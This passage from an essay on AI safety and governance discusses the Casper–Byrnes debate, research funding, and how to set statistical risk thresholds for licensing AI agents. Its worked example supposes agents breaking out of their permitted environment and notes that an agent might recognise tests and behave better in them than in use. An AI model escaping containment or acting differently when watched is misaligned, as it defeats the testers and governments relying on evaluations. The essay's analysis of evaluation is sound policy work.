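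An older dispute about face recognition shows the kind of problem such an approach might catch. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software and got 28 false matches with arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the group had used the default confidence setting of 80 per cent, and that police should use 99. Engineers can measure how many false matches and missed suspects each setting produces, but those measurements don't determine how many innocent people the police should be allowed to stop to catch one more suspect. When Amazon chose a default, it made that decision for every police force that kept the setting. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which discusses the dispute, proposes formal channels through which people can object before, during and after developers commit to particular values.

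Gabriel's argument that a technical method can limit the choice of values supports the same conclusion. But Lazar and Nelson's "only" is too strong if it means that every safety researcher has to study institutions. A better test for hidden aims is useful however little its inventor knows about power. Their argument is more persuasive when applied to the people who decide which research to do. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computers and expertise, as a core issue. The panel chose misalignment for its first brief. Both are proper subjects for scientists, and the attack on Hugging Face gave the panel a good reason for its choice. But choosing a subject directs governments' attention even if the scientists recommend nothing.

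Funding can have a similar effect. Industry pays for much of AI research, and Oweke thinks this skews the field towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. A company can benefit without falsifying anything, by paying for research on making a chatbot obey its users, which helps to sell the chatbot, and leaving others to study how obedient chatbots affect elections. Researchers who never discuss politics might not notice the pattern, or might not think it was their job to mention it.

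Another reason to join the two kinds of work is that people without technical knowledge may write rules that nobody can check. Suppose a law requires human oversight of every action an AI agent takes. A company could comply by paying someone to approve 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, or about one every 14 seconds. Anyone who had watched agents at work would have asked for a limit on how much one person could approve. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the dozens of governance measures already in use rarely track real-world effectiveness. These are good reasons for legislators to work with engineers, but they do not require engineers to choose the policy or legislators to run the laboratory.

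Some researchers would drop the boundaries within the field altogether. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary lines between kinds of work. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges that groups of researchers have clashed over their different priorities, but finds that their hopes for AI overlap a great deal. Both points are compatible with a division of labour, as long as specialists do not treat their own part as the whole field.

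### Whether alignment researchers think alignment is enough

In 2025 the AI researcher Stephen Casper accused much of the AI safety community of making that mistake. He argued that technical alignment could be enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe and the people controlling AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared alignment to nuclear engineering, which has largely succeeded in making reactors and bombs do what their owners want but has not removed the danger of nuclear war. He wanted the community to prioritize building governments' expertise, making companies more open and preparing for disasters.

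Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, replied that most alignment researchers do not believe a technical solution is enough. He often writes about the other obstacles himself, and said that practically every researcher he could think of also talked about governance and competition. He also noted that MIRI had moved from research to policy, that METR had grown out of an alignment organisation Christiano founded, and that a leading careers service was encouraging people to go into governance as well as technical work.

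Casper answered that large parts of the community act as if alignment were enough, whatever they say, and cited most of the people who work on interpretability, deception and the supervision of more capable systems. Byrnes called this circular, since a group defined by its technical work will naturally be doing technical work. He is right. Someone who works only on alignment may not think that alignment is enough.

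But Byrnes relied on his own examples, and neither man cited a survey. One participant in the same discussion came closer to the view Casper was attacking, arguing that AI systems much more competent than humans would make most of today's coordination problems obsolete, so the difficult period would last a few decades at most and much of the work in it would be technical. Casper also said he was speaking mainly to the leading AI companies and their allies. His criticism of them could be fair even if most alignment researchers agree with Byrnes.

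The two also disagreed about whether better alignment methods are necessary. Casper thought it more likely than not that existing methods were good enough, and that future disasters would mostly come from people who ignored them. Byrnes expected future systems to be much harder to align. He used the example of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. One group can design safer laboratories and make them cheaper, another can press scientists to use them, and a third can argue that some experiments should not happen. Designing the safest laboratories is not a waste of time just because some scientists fail to use them. The example supports specialisation, but it also shows that the groups depend on each other, since the people pressing for safer laboratories need to know what the designers can offer.

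### The work in between

Some work belongs to both fields because it develops the technical tools that rules about AI need. Researchers often call this work technical AI governance. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, ways to monitor large collections of chips, and methods for checking that a developer or a country is keeping an agreement. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations, the assessment of loss-of-control risk, and secure facilities for testing among its research priorities, which it sorts by area of policy.

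Risk thresholds raise both technical and political questions. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves. Suppose a government sets the threshold instead, and licenses an AI agent only if it breaks out of its permitted environment in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. Testers give the agent 300 tasks and it never breaks out. If the true rate were 1 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the agent meets the standard.

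Suppose customers give the agent a million tasks a day. A rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 breakouts a day. If the government tightened the threshold to one in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 clean runs, and the standard would still permit 1,000 breakouts a day. They would need over a billion clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that breakouts would average no more than one a year. This assumes that the agent does not recognise the tests and behave better in them than in use.

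| Question | Who is in a position to answer |
|---|---|
| How often does the agent break out in tests? | the testers |
| How many clean runs would support a given threshold? | statisticians |
| Will the agent behave the same way in use? | alignment researchers, though at present they often cannot |
| How many breakouts are acceptable in return for the agent's benefits? | a government that answers to the people at risk |
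| If the evidence is unclear, may the developer release the agent? | the same government |

A legislature that set the threshold without advice might demand a level of safety that no test could confirm. Testers who set it themselves would be deciding how much danger other people should accept. Testers can avoid both problems by reporting what each possible threshold would require and letting the government choose one in public. The same approach could work for the computing limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Researchers can estimate how quickly training becomes cheaper, but the size of the margin depends on whether governments would rather risk stopping harmless research or missing a dangerous project.

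The same engineer could design the test, explain the figures to a parliamentary committee and then campaign for a strict threshold in her free time. This would not make her figures less accurate, and other testers could repeat the runs if they had access to the agent. Without that access, they would have to rely on her word or the developer's, and it would matter much more who employed her.
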